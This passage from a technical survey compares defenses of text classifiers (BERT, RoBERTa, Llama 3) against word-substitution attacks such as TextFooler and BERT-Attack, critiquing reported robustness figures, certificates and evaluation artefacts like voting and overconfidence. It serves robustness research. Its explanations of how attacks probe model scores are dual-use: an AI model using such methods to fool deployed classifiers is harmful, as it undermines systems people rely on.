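Several groups have since trained these methods themselves. *GenFighter* (Islam, Serra and Jajodia, 2024) compared FreeLB++ with its own defense, which paraphrases suspicious texts. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* tested FreeLB on several networks, including DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) tested FreeLB on BERT, using 1,000 texts and averaging over three training runs. The table compares the accuracies from these papers under TextFooler with those from TextDefender. SST-2 consists of film-review sentences averaging 19 words.

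| Test | Defense | Data | Undefended | Defended | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | FreeLB++ | AG News | 19.1% | 51.5% | 32.4 |
| Islam and colleagues | FreeLB++ | AG News | 46.7% | 58.2% | 11.5 |
| Li and colleagues | FreeLB++ | IMDB | 10.3% | 45.3% | 35.0 |
| Islam and colleagues | FreeLB++ | IMDB | 8.8% | 22.1% | 13.3 |
| Islam and colleagues | FreeLB++ | SST-2 | 26.3% | 37.5% | 11.2 |
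| *Information Bottleneck* | FreeLB | SST-2 | 25.3% | 29.5% | 4.2 |
| *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* | FreeLB, on DeBERTa | SST-2 | 8.6% | 10.3% | 1.8 |

FreeLB++ helped BERT on all three of Islam and colleagues' datasets, but by only about a third as much as Li and colleagues had reported. The IMDB comparison is the most informative because the undefended models were about equally weak in the two studies, so the attacks were probably of similar strength. FreeLB++ gained 13 points there, compared with 35 in Li and colleagues' study. Under BERT-Attack, it gained 15 points on AG News, almost exactly TextDefender's figure. Under TextFooler, RanMASK beat FreeLB++ on AG News and, by 26 points, on IMDB. Voting, which TextDefender rules out for its comparisons, may have helped RanMASK there.

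On RoBERTa, FreeLB++ failed in two of Islam and colleagues' three tests. Clean accuracy fell to 33.4% on AG News, where guessing among the four categories would give 25%, and to 51.8% on SST-2, where guessing would give 50%. On IMDB, training worked normally and clean accuracy was 94.3%. Adversarial training can be unstable even with a bound. For example, one of Zhu and colleagues' five PGD-K runs failed on one task. Without a bound, a step length that suits one network's vectors may be far too large for another's, which could be what happened here. Whatever the cause, anyone using FreeLB++ on a new network would need to tune it again.

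*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) also tests FreeLB. It reports IMDB accuracies of 28.9% under TextFooler, 25.8% under TextBugger and 21.8% under BERT-Attack, all within three points of TextDefender's. On AG News under TextFooler, FreeLB kept 49.9% accuracy, compared with 31.6% in TextDefender. That is nearly as high as the score that made FreeLB++ seem exceptional. InfoBERT was within four points of FreeLB on IMDB under every attack here, but about ten points behind in TextDefender.

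The gain in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* is probably small because the paper uses TextAttack's default settings, which don't limit how many words TextFooler may change. In the same tests, PGD-K added only 0.2 points for DeBERTa and 2.1 for BERT. These models also had the loose bound of 1, which their five steps could never reach, so removing the bound isn't enough to make a model resist an unrestricted attacker. The *Information Bottleneck* paper capped the changes at 15% and found slightly larger gains, three to five points under each of four attacks.

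Abouzaid and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3, a Meta language model with eight billion parameters, about 70 times as many as BERT's base version. They fine-tuned it to check facts (FEVER) and to answer questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) or concern everyday knowledge (CSQA) or social situations (SIQA). They then attacked it with TextFooler, TextBugger, a WordNet-based synonym attack and random-looking typos.

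| Dataset | Clean, undefended | Clean, FreeLB | Under attack, undefended | Under attack, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.8% | 76.3% | 24.5% | 67.3% |
| HotpotQA | 44.0% | 46.8% | 51.0% | 43.8% |
| CSQA | 68.1% | 74.1% | 48.0% | 22.1% |
| SIQA | 52.6% | 82.1% | 40.6% | 65.0% |

FreeLB raised clean accuracy on all four tasks, but it made the model much more vulnerable on CSQA and somewhat more on HotpotQA. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that protection against shifted vectors doesn't reliably carry over to changed words. They found only small gains on two datasets from outside the training material, one of which has just 80 examples.

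Some of these figures may be unreliable. The undefended model's accuracy on HotpotQA is higher under attack than on clean text, which can't happen if both tests use the same questions and the attacker only changes correct answers. Abouzaid and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong, so for models that never refuse to answer, this rate and the accuracy under attack should add up to 100%. For FreeLB on FEVER, they add up to 110%, so the 67.3% may really be 57.3%. The gains of 25 and 30 points on clean text from FEVER and SIQA are much larger than any on GLUE, which may mean that the undefended model had less fine-tuning, although the paper describes the same fine-tuning for all models. The fall on CSQA is too large for these problems to explain easily, but a single run can't show whether it would happen again.

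Other recent papers reuse TextDefender's scores without training the models again. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, list accuracies of 29.0% for FreeLB and 45.3% for FreeLB++ on IMDB under TextFooler. These and most of their other baselines are within half a point of TextDefender's, and the clean accuracies match too, so they almost certainly come from there. Bouri and Saoud report 90.6% for their own method, but they attacked it with TextFooler's original settings on 500 reviews, while the FreeLB++ figure comes from an attack with TextDefender's limits. The 45-point difference therefore reflects both a different defense and different attack settings, a kind of comparison that TextDefender was meant to replace.

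## Training on attack examples and synonym sets

FreeLB and similar methods shift word vectors without accounting for which words an attacker might use. Two other kinds of defense use actual words. One trains on the texts that an attack produces, and the other trains on the region around a word's synonyms. Both work better when the defender knows the attack in advance, and researchers disagree about whether a fair test should allow that.

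### Adding attack examples to the training set

*Better Robustness by More Coverage* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls the first method adversarial data augmentation. It adds altered texts that fooled one classifier to the training data for the next.

The defender can add the altered texts to the originals or replace the originals with them, and can generate them once or repeatedly as the model changes. Repeating the attack is slow, so Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, built a faster one, A2T. It ranks all the words by importance from one gradient computation instead of deleting each word in turn, and it checks sentence meaning with a smaller network than TextFooler's. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took A2T 5,988 seconds and TextFooler 17,268.

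### Three results that disagree

The table compares three experiments. Morris and colleagues ran the first for the TextAttack paper and the second for their reevaluation of TextFooler and the genetic attack. Li and colleagues ran the third for TextDefender. Arrows lead from the undefended model to the defended one.

| | TextAttack's LSTM | BERT on film-review sentences | BERT in TextDefender |
|---|---|---|---|
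| Original training texts | 3,000 film-review sentences | 9,595 film-review sentences | AG News; IMDB |
| Attack examples | Replace the originals, regenerated periodically | Added to the originals once | Added to the originals |
| Reported results | One figure per attack | Average of five models | One figure per attack |
| Clean accuracy | 77.30% → 61.85% | Little change | AG News 94.5% → 94.4%; IMDB 92.1% → 91.9% |
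| Accuracy under TextFooler | 2.23% → 29.63% | No significant change | AG News 19.1% → 38.6%; IMDB 10.3% → 19.0% |
| Accuracy under BERT-Attack | – | – | AG News 27.2% → 42.9%; IMDB 5.8% → 7.4% |

The LSTM became more robust, but its accuracy on clean text fell sharply, probably in large part because attack examples replaced the original sentences in its training data. The retrained LSTM has higher overall accuracy than the original only when an attacker alters more than 36% of the texts. Its accuracy also rose under two attacks it had not trained on, DeepWordBug (23.46% to 40.09%) and BAE (25.51% to 39.36%). It did worse than before under two weaker attacks because its clean accuracy was now so low.

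In the second experiment, TextFooler produced 7,382 training examples, and TFAdjusted, a version with much stricter rules about preserving meaning, produced 825. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust to either attack. TextFooler sometimes changes a sentence's meaning without changing its label. For example, it turned "always watchable yet hardly memorable" into "always watchable yet just memorable", which is still labeled negative in the training set. TFAdjusted avoids many such mistakes but supplies few examples.

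### Chance, data and stale examples

Morris and colleagues discuss the disagreement in an appendix. Their retrained models varied a lot in robustness, both between random starting points and between epochs (passes through the training set) of the same run. They suggest that Jin and colleagues, who had reported that training on TextFooler's examples helped, may have trained only one model per training set and happened to see an increase. The LSTM and TextDefender results need the same caution because they were reported without the spread between runs. The IMDB gain of 1.6 points under BERT-Attack is too small to count even before allowing for such variation.

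The large gain on AG News is unlikely to be due to chance, though, because Si and colleagues found almost the same gain. In their AG News test, augmentation raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 25.5% to 44.6%. The gains on IMDB were much smaller, from 1.6% to 3.1% for BERT and from 6.4% to 12.5% for RoBERTa. They call ordinary augmentation ineffective against a fresh attack, which fits their IMDB results but not their AG News result.

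The data matter. Yoo and Qi trained BERT with A2T three times on each of four datasets, then attacked it with TextFooler under the attack's original settings.

| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, A2T training |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| Film-review sentences | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| SNLI | 97.5% | 92.2% |

The film-review sentences come from the dataset on which Morris and colleagues had found no gain, so that result may depend as much on the data as on the method. Text length doesn't explain the pattern, since Yelp reviews are long too.

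The result also depends on how strict the test is. When Yoo and Qi attacked the same film-review models with A2T, which allows fewer changes than TextFooler, the success rate fell from 20.9% to 13.2%. An unrestricted attack that succeeds on nine sentences in ten can hide an improvement like this. But Morris and colleagues found no gain under TFAdjusted either, though it is also strict.

Yoo and Qi first train for one epoch on clean text. Before each of the next three epochs, they attack the current model and add new examples equal to 20% of the training set, or about 1,700 film-review sentences. The examples therefore target the model's current weaknesses. Morris and colleagues generate theirs only once, and a retrained model may no longer have the weaknesses those examples exploit.

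Si and colleagues found that attack examples made against one model can fail against a retrained version of it. They stored the texts that TextFooler had produced to attack a BERT classifier on IMDB. That classifier got only 3.5% of the texts right. They then fine-tuned BERT again on the same data, changing only the random seed. The new model got 76.6% of the stored texts right, although it had no defense, and a fresh attack cut its accuracy to 1.6%.

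Testing a defense on stored attack examples is therefore misleading. Yoo and Qi report that their A2T model correctly classifies 94% of the IMDB texts that TextFooler had used to fool an ordinary BERT. Much of that might come from training with a new random seed, and a new TextFooler attack on the A2T model still succeeds on 66% of the reviews.

Regenerating examples may not always be better. Si and colleagues tried it with RoBERTa on SST-2, combined with a mixing technique described below, and accuracy under TextFooler fell from 16.8% to 7.7%. They suspect that a half-trained model produces easy, unhelpful examples in the first few epochs. Training on clean data for the first epoch, as Yoo and Qi do, may avoid this problem, but none of these papers compares the two schedules directly.

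Some of the benefit may also come from having more training text. Yoo and Qi tested SSMBA, a standard augmentation method that involves no attack, with about the same number of added examples. On IMDB, it cut A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 29.5%, nearly half the reduction from A2T training, which cut it to 12.7%. SSMBA didn't help on film-review sentences.

### Does the protection carry over to other attacks?

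Yoo and Qi criticize earlier papers for testing augmented models mainly against the attack that generated their training examples. Improvement against that attack is "hardly surprising" and is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks.

A2T takes its replacements from counter-fitted neighbours, but in the A2T paper's IMDB experiments, training with it also weakened attacks that use other word sources. The success rate of PWWS, which uses WordNet, fell from 87.5% to 70.9%, and that of particle swarm search with HowNet words fell from 43.8% to 16.5%.

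A variant of A2T that takes replacements from BERT's predictions was less reliable. On Yelp, training with it raised the success rate of TextFooler, a different attack, from 55.9% to 67.7%. It also lowered BERT's clean accuracy on all four datasets, whereas ordinary A2T raised it slightly on three. Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT's suggestions often change the meaning of the text, which would make the model learn from wrongly labelled examples.

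TextDefender's main text doesn't specify which attack generated its training examples. If they all came from TextFooler, the poor result under BERT-Attack on IMDB would mean that the defense failed to generalize to substitute words from a new source. The result would be more worrying if the model had trained on BERT-Attack's own examples.

### MixADA: mixing the examples

MixADA, which Si and colleagues also call AMDA, tries to cover more of the search space by averaging pairs of training examples. For two examples with representations *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ and labels *y*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ, it trains on

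*x̂* = λ*x*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*x*ⱼ and *ŷ* = λ*y*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*y*ⱼ,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7, a positive and a negative review combine into an example whose correct answer is 70% positive and 30% negative. Either example can be an original text or an attacked one. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) points out that when a clean text is mixed with its own attacked version, ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which λ is 0 or 1.

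Words can't be averaged, so MixADA averages the vectors inside BERT, at layer 7, 9 or 12, chosen at random. The SMix version mixes only the vector that summarizes the whole text, while the TMix version mixes the vectors of all the tokens. The training loss includes the mixed examples as well as the ordinary ones.

The gains were large in the original tests. On IMDB under TextFooler, RoBERTa's accuracy was 12.5% with plain augmentation and 51.8% with TMix added. For BERT, the best version raised accuracy from 3.1% to 17.4%. TextDefender found no such advantage. Under TextFooler, MixADA had 37.5% accuracy on AG News, compared with 38.6% for plain augmentation, and both had 19.0% on IMDB. Under TextBugger, MixADA was about seven points worse than plain augmentation on AG News and five points worse on IMDB.

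Part of the difference may come from the model, since Si and colleagues' most striking result was for RoBERTa and TextDefender used BERT. Tuning may also matter, since Si and colleagues searched for a good number of attack examples and a good distribution for λ, and found no setting of λ that worked best across datasets. Someone who reuses their settings elsewhere may lose much of the benefit.

### Training on the worst point in a synonym region

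DNE and ASCC avoid running a word-by-word attack during training. They represent each word by a point in the convex hull of its own vector and its synonyms' vectors. If these vectors are *v*₁, …, *v*_T, any such point has the form

*v̂* = *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*_T*v*_T, with every *w*ⱼ ≥ 0 and *w*₁ + … + *w*_T = 1.

With "good", "great" and "fine", the weights might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To find the point that raises the model's loss most, both methods write the weights as

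*w*ⱼ = exp(*u*ⱼ) / (exp(*u*₁) + … + exp(*u*_T))

and adjust the numbers *u*ⱼ in the direction that raises the loss. The weights stay positive and add up to one whatever the values of *u*ⱼ, so the point can't leave the hull and the search needs no projection. It also adjusts the weights of all the words in the text at the same time, instead of testing replacements one by one.

Zhou and colleagues start DNE's search from random weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A parameter of the distribution controls whether the starting point is close to a single word or near the average of all the words. The network trains on every point along the search path. At test time, DNE draws random points again for several copies of the text and combines the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones.

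DNE also includes the synonyms of each synonym during training. If an attacker changes "good" to "great", the random draws at test time come from the region around "great", part of which may lie outside the region around "good". This extension matters more than any other part of the method. On IMDB, under a version of the genetic attack without its language-model filter, full DNE had 75.4% accuracy, compared with 30.4% without the extension and 40.8% without the search for worse points. The extension could bring in words with different meanings, since Jia and colleagues had found that long chains of neighbours connect "good" to "terrible". DNE goes only two steps and gives the more distant words less than half the weight of the direct synonyms.

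ASCC addresses a different problem, that most points in the hull don't correspond to any word. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* adds a penalty on the entropy of the weights,

*H* = −(*w*₁ log *w*₁ + … + *w*_T log *w*_T),

which is zero when one word has all the weight and highest when all the words share it equally. The search therefore prefers points near actual words. On IMDB, raising the penalty from zero to its strongest setting increased accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 78.3%. A later method in *Less is More* (2023) keeps the hull but replaces the gradient. It shifts weight towards synonyms that make the text's words or word sequences rarer.

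Both methods did very well in their original tests, which mostly used small networks and gave the defender the attacker's synonym list. Under the unfiltered genetic attack on IMDB, an LSTM trained with DNE kept 77.2% accuracy, against 32.0% for one trained on attack examples. The gap was smaller with BERT, which Zhou and colleagues tested only on SNLI. The accuracies there were 61.6% and 58.2%, a difference within the margin of error for 1,000 texts.

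In TextDefender, where the defender's synonym list differs from the attacker's, DNE does worse than plain augmentation on AG News under TextFooler (28.7% compared with 38.6%) but better on IMDB (28.0% compared with 19.0%). ASCC does about as well as DNE on AG News and no better than augmentation on IMDB, where it also lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points.

### What the attacker's synonyms are worth

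Li and colleagues measured the effect of the synonym list by training DNE, ASCC and the certified defense SAFER on AG News twice, once with the defenses' own GloVe synonyms and once with the attacker's counter-fitted ones.

| Defense | TextFooler, own list | TextFooler, attacker's list | TextBugger, own list | TextBugger, attacker's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 41.2% | 55.4% |
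| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 44.2% |

Having the attacker's synonym list raises accuracy under TextFooler by 14.8 points for SAFER, 16.2 for DNE and 10.8 for ASCC. An undefended BERT has 19.1% accuracy under this attack, so more than half of each defense's total improvement comes from the list. Clean accuracy falls by less than a point. Even with the list, none of the three reaches the 51.5% that FreeLB++ achieved without one.

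These gains may overstate the value of knowing the attacker's choices, because the two lists also differ in quality. A defense trained with ordinary GloVe neighbours, which include antonyms, may learn to treat "cheaper" as a harmless substitute for "expensive". Li and colleagues could have separated the two effects by giving the defender an equally clean list that was independent of the attacker's, such as one from WordNet. The experiment covers only AG News, where antonyms should do less harm than in film reviews because they rarely change the topic of a news item.

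### Is it fair to use different lists?

Li and colleagues consider shared lists unrealistic, so they recommend that future papers report results under the assumption that the defender has no access to the attacker's list.

The argument against this is that the certified defenses of Jia and colleagues and Ye and colleagues, and also DNE, are designed for a stated set of substitutions. A wrong prediction when the attacker uses words outside that set doesn't show that they fail at their intended task.

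When the attacker and defender use different synonym lists, almost every successful attack could include at least one word from outside the defender's list. If half of the attacker's replacements are on that list and an attack changes five words independently, the chance that all five replacements are on it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. SAFER's 31.8% is therefore very weak evidence about whether its guarantee holds.

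This argument is strongest for certified defenses, since their guarantee is the main reason to use them. It is weaker for DNE and ASCC, which offer no proof and must be judged by their results. The ASCC paper cites spam filtering and malware detection as reasons to care about robustness, and in both cases the attacker is free to choose the words. Anyone considering such a defense needs to know how it performs against unfamiliar synonyms, even if its developers promised nothing about them.

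A benchmark could serve both purposes by reporting results with each list, as Li and colleagues did for these three defenses, and by counting the successful attacks that use only words on the defender's list. This count would separate failures within the stated set from protection lost outside it.

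## Certified defenses and the effect of voting

A certificate guarantees that a classifier gives the right label to a text and to every altered version in a stated set. The set is usually too large to check one version at a time, so certified defenses either compute bounds on the network's outputs or have the classifier vote over many randomly altered copies of the text and calculate how much that vote can change.

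### Passing ranges through the network

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range. Jia and colleagues begin with ranges wide enough to include the vectors of a word and all its allowed replacements. They then compute each layer's ranges from those of the layer before it, through to the output.

Suppose a unit in the network computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and *b* between −0.1 and 0.3. Its result is at least 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 2 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.3. If, at the network's output, the lowest possible score of the right category is above the highest possible score of every other category, no allowed combination of words can change the label.

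The ranges are often wider than necessary because the calculation doesn't account for how values depend on each other. If two units both pass on the same value *a*, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the calculated range is −1 to 1. Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by training the network to keep the upper limit on its loss low, which makes the ranges much tighter. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies the same technique to character changes as well as synonyms.

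Deep networks are harder to certify with interval bounds. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no interval-bound result for BERT because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too loose to use. That paper proposes a rival method, but Ye and colleagues also found the early interval methods inapplicable to BERT, because those methods work on whole-word vectors while BERT splits words into pieces.

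This may be why TextDefender has no results for interval methods. Li and colleagues include two in their classification of defenses, one for LSTMs and one for Transformers, the family that includes BERT. Neither appears in their result tables, where every model is based on BERT. The benchmark's findings about certified defenses therefore cover only SAFER and RanMASK, which both rely on altered copies.

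### How SAFER limits the shift in a vote

SAFER makes many copies of a text, replaces each word at random with one from a set of related words, classifies every copy, and outputs the category with the most votes. This technique, called randomized smoothing, works without using any information about the network's internal workings.

If an attacker changes "perfect" to "spotless", SAFER draws that word from the set around "spotless" instead of the set around "perfect". Suppose each set has 100 words and they share 95. Then 95% of the draws can come out the same as before, and the change can affect at most 5% of the copies. Let *q*ᵢ be the smallest overlap between the set for word *i* and the set for any of its allowed synonyms. Whatever the attacker does, no category's share of the vote can change by more than

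*q* = 1 − *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*_L.

An attack could lower the right category's share by *q* and raise the runner-up's by *q*, so Ye and colleagues certify a text only if the gap between the two exceeds 2*q*.

The earlier example, "Perfect performance by the actor", might have overlaps of 0.95 for "perfect", 0.96 for "performance" and 0.98 for "actor" (these numbers are invented). The other two words have no synonyms, so their overlap is 1. The product is 0.894 and *q* is 0.106, so the gap must exceed 21.2 points. If 82% of the copies vote "positive" and 18% "negative", the gap is 64 points. Even the worst combination of synonyms leaves "positive" with at least 71.4%, so the text is certified. If the vote is 58% to 42%, the gap is only 16 points and the text is not certified, although there may be no substitution that would change the label. Ye and colleagues prove that no tighter bound is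 possible from the vote shares alone.

Long texts need much larger overlaps. With 100 replaceable words and an overlap of 0.99 for each, *q* is 0.63, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough for a certificate. Ye and colleagues therefore choose the sets by following chains of synonyms and keeping the *K* nearest words in the chain. If the chain has no more than *K* words, all its words have the same set and the overlap is complete. A larger *K* makes certificates easier to obtain but fills the copies with less related words. The table shows the effect for a small convolutional network on IMDB.

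| *K* | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Clean accuracy can fall more on other data. In the causal intervention paper's comparison, SAFER's clean accuracy had to drop from 96% to 82% for the method to gain some robustness.

SAFER can't classify every possible copy, so it estimates the vote shares from a sample, and its certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%. A smaller sample gives a weaker certificate. If all 16 copies in a sample vote the same way, one can be 99% confident only that the true share is at least 75%. If all 100 copies in a larger sample agree, that minimum rises to 95.5%.

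### How RanMASK uses hidden words

RanMASK hides a fixed share of the words, chosen at random, in each copy of a text and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions for the copies. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the idea to programs that rank search results, explains that this helps because a copy with most of its words hidden is unlikely to show all the changed words when the attacker has changed only a few. The changed words that still show are usually too few to fool the classifier.

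The certificate needs only the copies that show none of the changed words, since these are identical to copies of the original text and get the same labels. If a text has *L* words, each copy shows *k* of them and the attacker changes *d*, the share of such copies is

C(*L* − *d*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. An average AG News item has 44 words, so hiding 90% leaves about four visible. If the attacker changes five words, 61% of the copies show none of them, and a vote that was unanimous before the attack keeps its majority. With seven changed words the share drops to 49%, and the guarantee is gone.

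*MaskPure* (2024), which presents a related defense, lists RanMASK's certificates for AG News. When RanMASK hid 40% of the words, its accuracy was 96.2% and its median certificate covered one changed word. When it hid 90%, accuracy fell to 91.1%, but the median certificate covered five changed words.

RanMASK's certificate covers any replacement words, including those that BERT-Attack proposes, but only a few per text, whereas TextDefender lets the attacker change about 13 words in an average news item. SAFER's certificate covers changes to every word, but only to synonyms on its list. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may use other words and suggest adding a placeholder for unknown words to every synonym set, but they don't test this.

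Certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum, unlike accuracy under attack, so a low figure may just mean that the bound is loose. For example, SAFER certified only 24.92% of Amazon reviews, but an attacker might not be able to break the other 75%.

### SAFER and RanMASK in TextDefender

Li and colleagues attacked both defenses and did not compute certificates. The table gives their results.

| Dataset | Defense | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
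|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| AG News | SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
| AG News | RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| IMDB | None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| IMDB | SAFER | 91.5% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| IMDB | RanMASK | 92.3% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |

On AG News, RanMASK is more robust than SAFER under every attack and has the best result of all the defenses under BERT-Attack. Its clean accuracy falls from 94.5% to 91.7%, which is unsurprising because the classifier sees about four words of each news item at a time.

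On IMDB the order is reversed, with SAFER ahead of RanMASK by 17.5 points under TextFooler and 22 under TextBugger. SAFER is second only to FreeLB++ under all three attacks. The rounding of the figures suggests that only 200 reviews were tested, but even with a sample that small, both gaps are well outside the margin of error. Li and colleagues' claim that RanMASK is the best of the certified defenses when none of them has the attacker's synonyms is true only of their AG News results.

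They attribute the robustness of both methods to combining predictions, citing the larger number of queries the attacks needed. On IMDB, TextFooler made 1,702 queries per review against SAFER and 488 against an undefended BERT. Random noise in the scores may also have contributed. If the defense draws new copies for every query, the score changes slightly even when the text doesn't, which can distort a greedy attack's estimate of each word's effect. This noise is about 2.5 times as large with the 16 copies used for IMDB as with the 100 used for AG News. But RanMASK also used 16 copies and did much worse than SAFER under TextFooler, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

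These results don't test the certificates themselves. SAFER's attackers used words from outside its list. When SAFER used the attacker's list, its accuracy under TextFooler was 14.8 points higher. RanMASK's attackers could change more words than its certificates usually cover. Li and colleagues also averaged the copies' scores, while both proofs apply to voting.

### Counting votes instead of averaging scores

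Li and colleagues repeated the AG News test with votes, changing only how they combined the predictions. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler and includes a version of RanMASK that hides only 5% of the words.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Averaged scores | Votes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% | 46.8 |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% | 47.1 |
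| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 10.0 |

With votes, SAFER appears far more robust than any defense in the main comparison, including FreeLB++ at 51.5%. A vote hides the small drops in confidence that guide TextFooler's search. Suppose all 100 copies get the right label with about 99% confidence, and replacing one word lowers this to 70%. An attacker who sees the average can tell that the replacement helped and build on it, but one who sees only the vote gets 100 to 0 both times. If no replacement for a word changes the count, the attack skips that word, even when changing it together with two others would have flipped the label.

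The difference between the two versions of RanMASK supports this explanation. When RanMASK hides 90% of the words, the copies have little in common and their votes are often split, so the attacker can still see the vote count change. When it hides 5%, the copies are nearly identical and their votes are usually the same.

Hiding 5% of the words also gives no useful certificate. In a 44-word text, this means hiding two words, so a single changed word is still visible in 95% of the copies. With averaged scores, this version is only 2.4 points better than no defense. Voting adds 47 points and puts it ahead of the version that hides 90%, which does have certificates. The gain must therefore come mainly from obstructing the attack's search.

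Voting would still protect a real system from someone who runs TextFooler unchanged. Two simple tests could show whether it would also protect against an attacker who adapts. One is to attack the averaged version of SAFER and submit the successful texts to the voting version. The other is to use an attack that needs only the predicted label, such as LBA. Li and colleagues published neither test.

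### Overconfidence has a similar effect

A single classifier can also withhold useful scores from an attacker. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, changed only a model's confidence and made it look up to three times as robust. They divided its logits by a number *T*, called the temperature, before the softmax:

*P*(*c*) = exp(*l*_c / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*l*ᵢ / *T*).

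A very small *T* pushes the probability of the predicted category towards 100%, and a very large *T* makes all categories almost equally likely. Either way, the category with the largest logit stays the same, so the prediction does not change. The table shows results for DeBERTa on film-review sentences under two synonym attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, and the typo attack DeepWordBug.

| Model | Clean | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
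|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.96% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Same model, very small *T* | 88.96% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Same model, very large *T* | 88.96% | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |
| FreeLB | 88.74% | 19.51% | 24.55% | 24.52% |
| PGD-K | 88.24% | 19.92% | 26.70% | 26.05% |
| PGD-K with normalized gradients | 88.59% | 58.02% | 64.45% | 67.02% |

Lowering *T* adds 36.5 points under TextFooler, while FreeLB adds 1.7. But the overconfident model gives every text the same label as the original model, so every adversarial example that works against the original also works against it.

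Raina and colleagues explain that when a model is extremely confident, an attacker sees almost no change in its scores. With only two categories, dividing the logits by *T* doesn't change how the attack ranks its candidates, so an attacker with exact scores could proceed as before. The obstacle is presumably rounding, because a computer that stores about seven digits records a probability of 99.9999999% as 1 and loses small differences. A vote among 100 copies is much coarser, with only 101 possible values for each category.

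Developers can cause this problem without meaning to. In the last row of the table, the training procedure rescaled the gradients to a standard size, a step borrowed from a method for images. This made the model almost 100% confident in nearly all its predictions and tripled its apparent robustness. Someone who didn't check the confidence could easily credit the adversarial training for the increase.

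A tester who has the logits can choose a more suitable *T* before running the attack. Raina and colleagues found that a simple correction to *T* removed most of the apparent gain, and that searching for the best *T* removed almost all of it. They recommend adjusting *T* in every robustness test. This adjustment wouldn't work on a vote, because the vote count doesn't include the copies' individual scores.

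### Certificates for more than synonyms

SAFER treats every word in a set as an equally likely replacement and covers only substitutions. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extend randomized smoothing to four kinds of change, each with its own type of random noise:

- For synonyms, closer words are more likely to replace the original than distant ones.
- For changes in word order, the defense shuffles positions at random.
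- For inserted words, it adds random numbers from a bell curve to the word vectors.
- For deleted words, it keeps each word's vector or sets it to zero at random.

The proofs again depend on vote shares. For bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, the prediction can't change as long as the total shift in the vectors is shorter than

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)),

where *p*_A and *p*_B are the vote shares of the two leading categories and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If the vote is 90% to 10%, *R* is 1.28σ. Zhang and colleagues say that this certificate for insertions can also cover the other three kinds of change, since all of them shift the vectors.

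They tested LSTMs and BERT on AG News, Amazon and IMDB with five attacks, and reported an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. This average combines different kinds of changes to the text, while SAFER's 87.35% on IMDB covers only synonym substitutions, so the two figures aren't comparable.

### Attack results under the name of certificates

Bouri and Saoud claim a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB for their 2025 method, the Growth Bound Matrix. Each entry *M*ᵢⱼ of this matrix is an upper limit on how fast output *i* can change when input *j* changes. If an attack shifts the inputs by δ, output *i* therefore changes by at most

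*M*ᵢ₁|δ₁| + *M*ᵢ₂|δ₂| + … + *M*ᵢₙ|δₙ|.

During training, they add the sum of all the entries to the loss, so that changes to the input affect the network's output less. For one LSTM, this reduced the sum from 96.50 to 45.33.

The inequality is sound and could be the basis of a certificate. A certificate would require applying it to every allowed substitution in a text, tracing the effect to the final scores, and checking that the correct label still scores highest. Bouri and Saoud's formulas cover only a single LSTM cell or a convolutional layer, not the full computation from text to label, and their results table gives only accuracy under attack.

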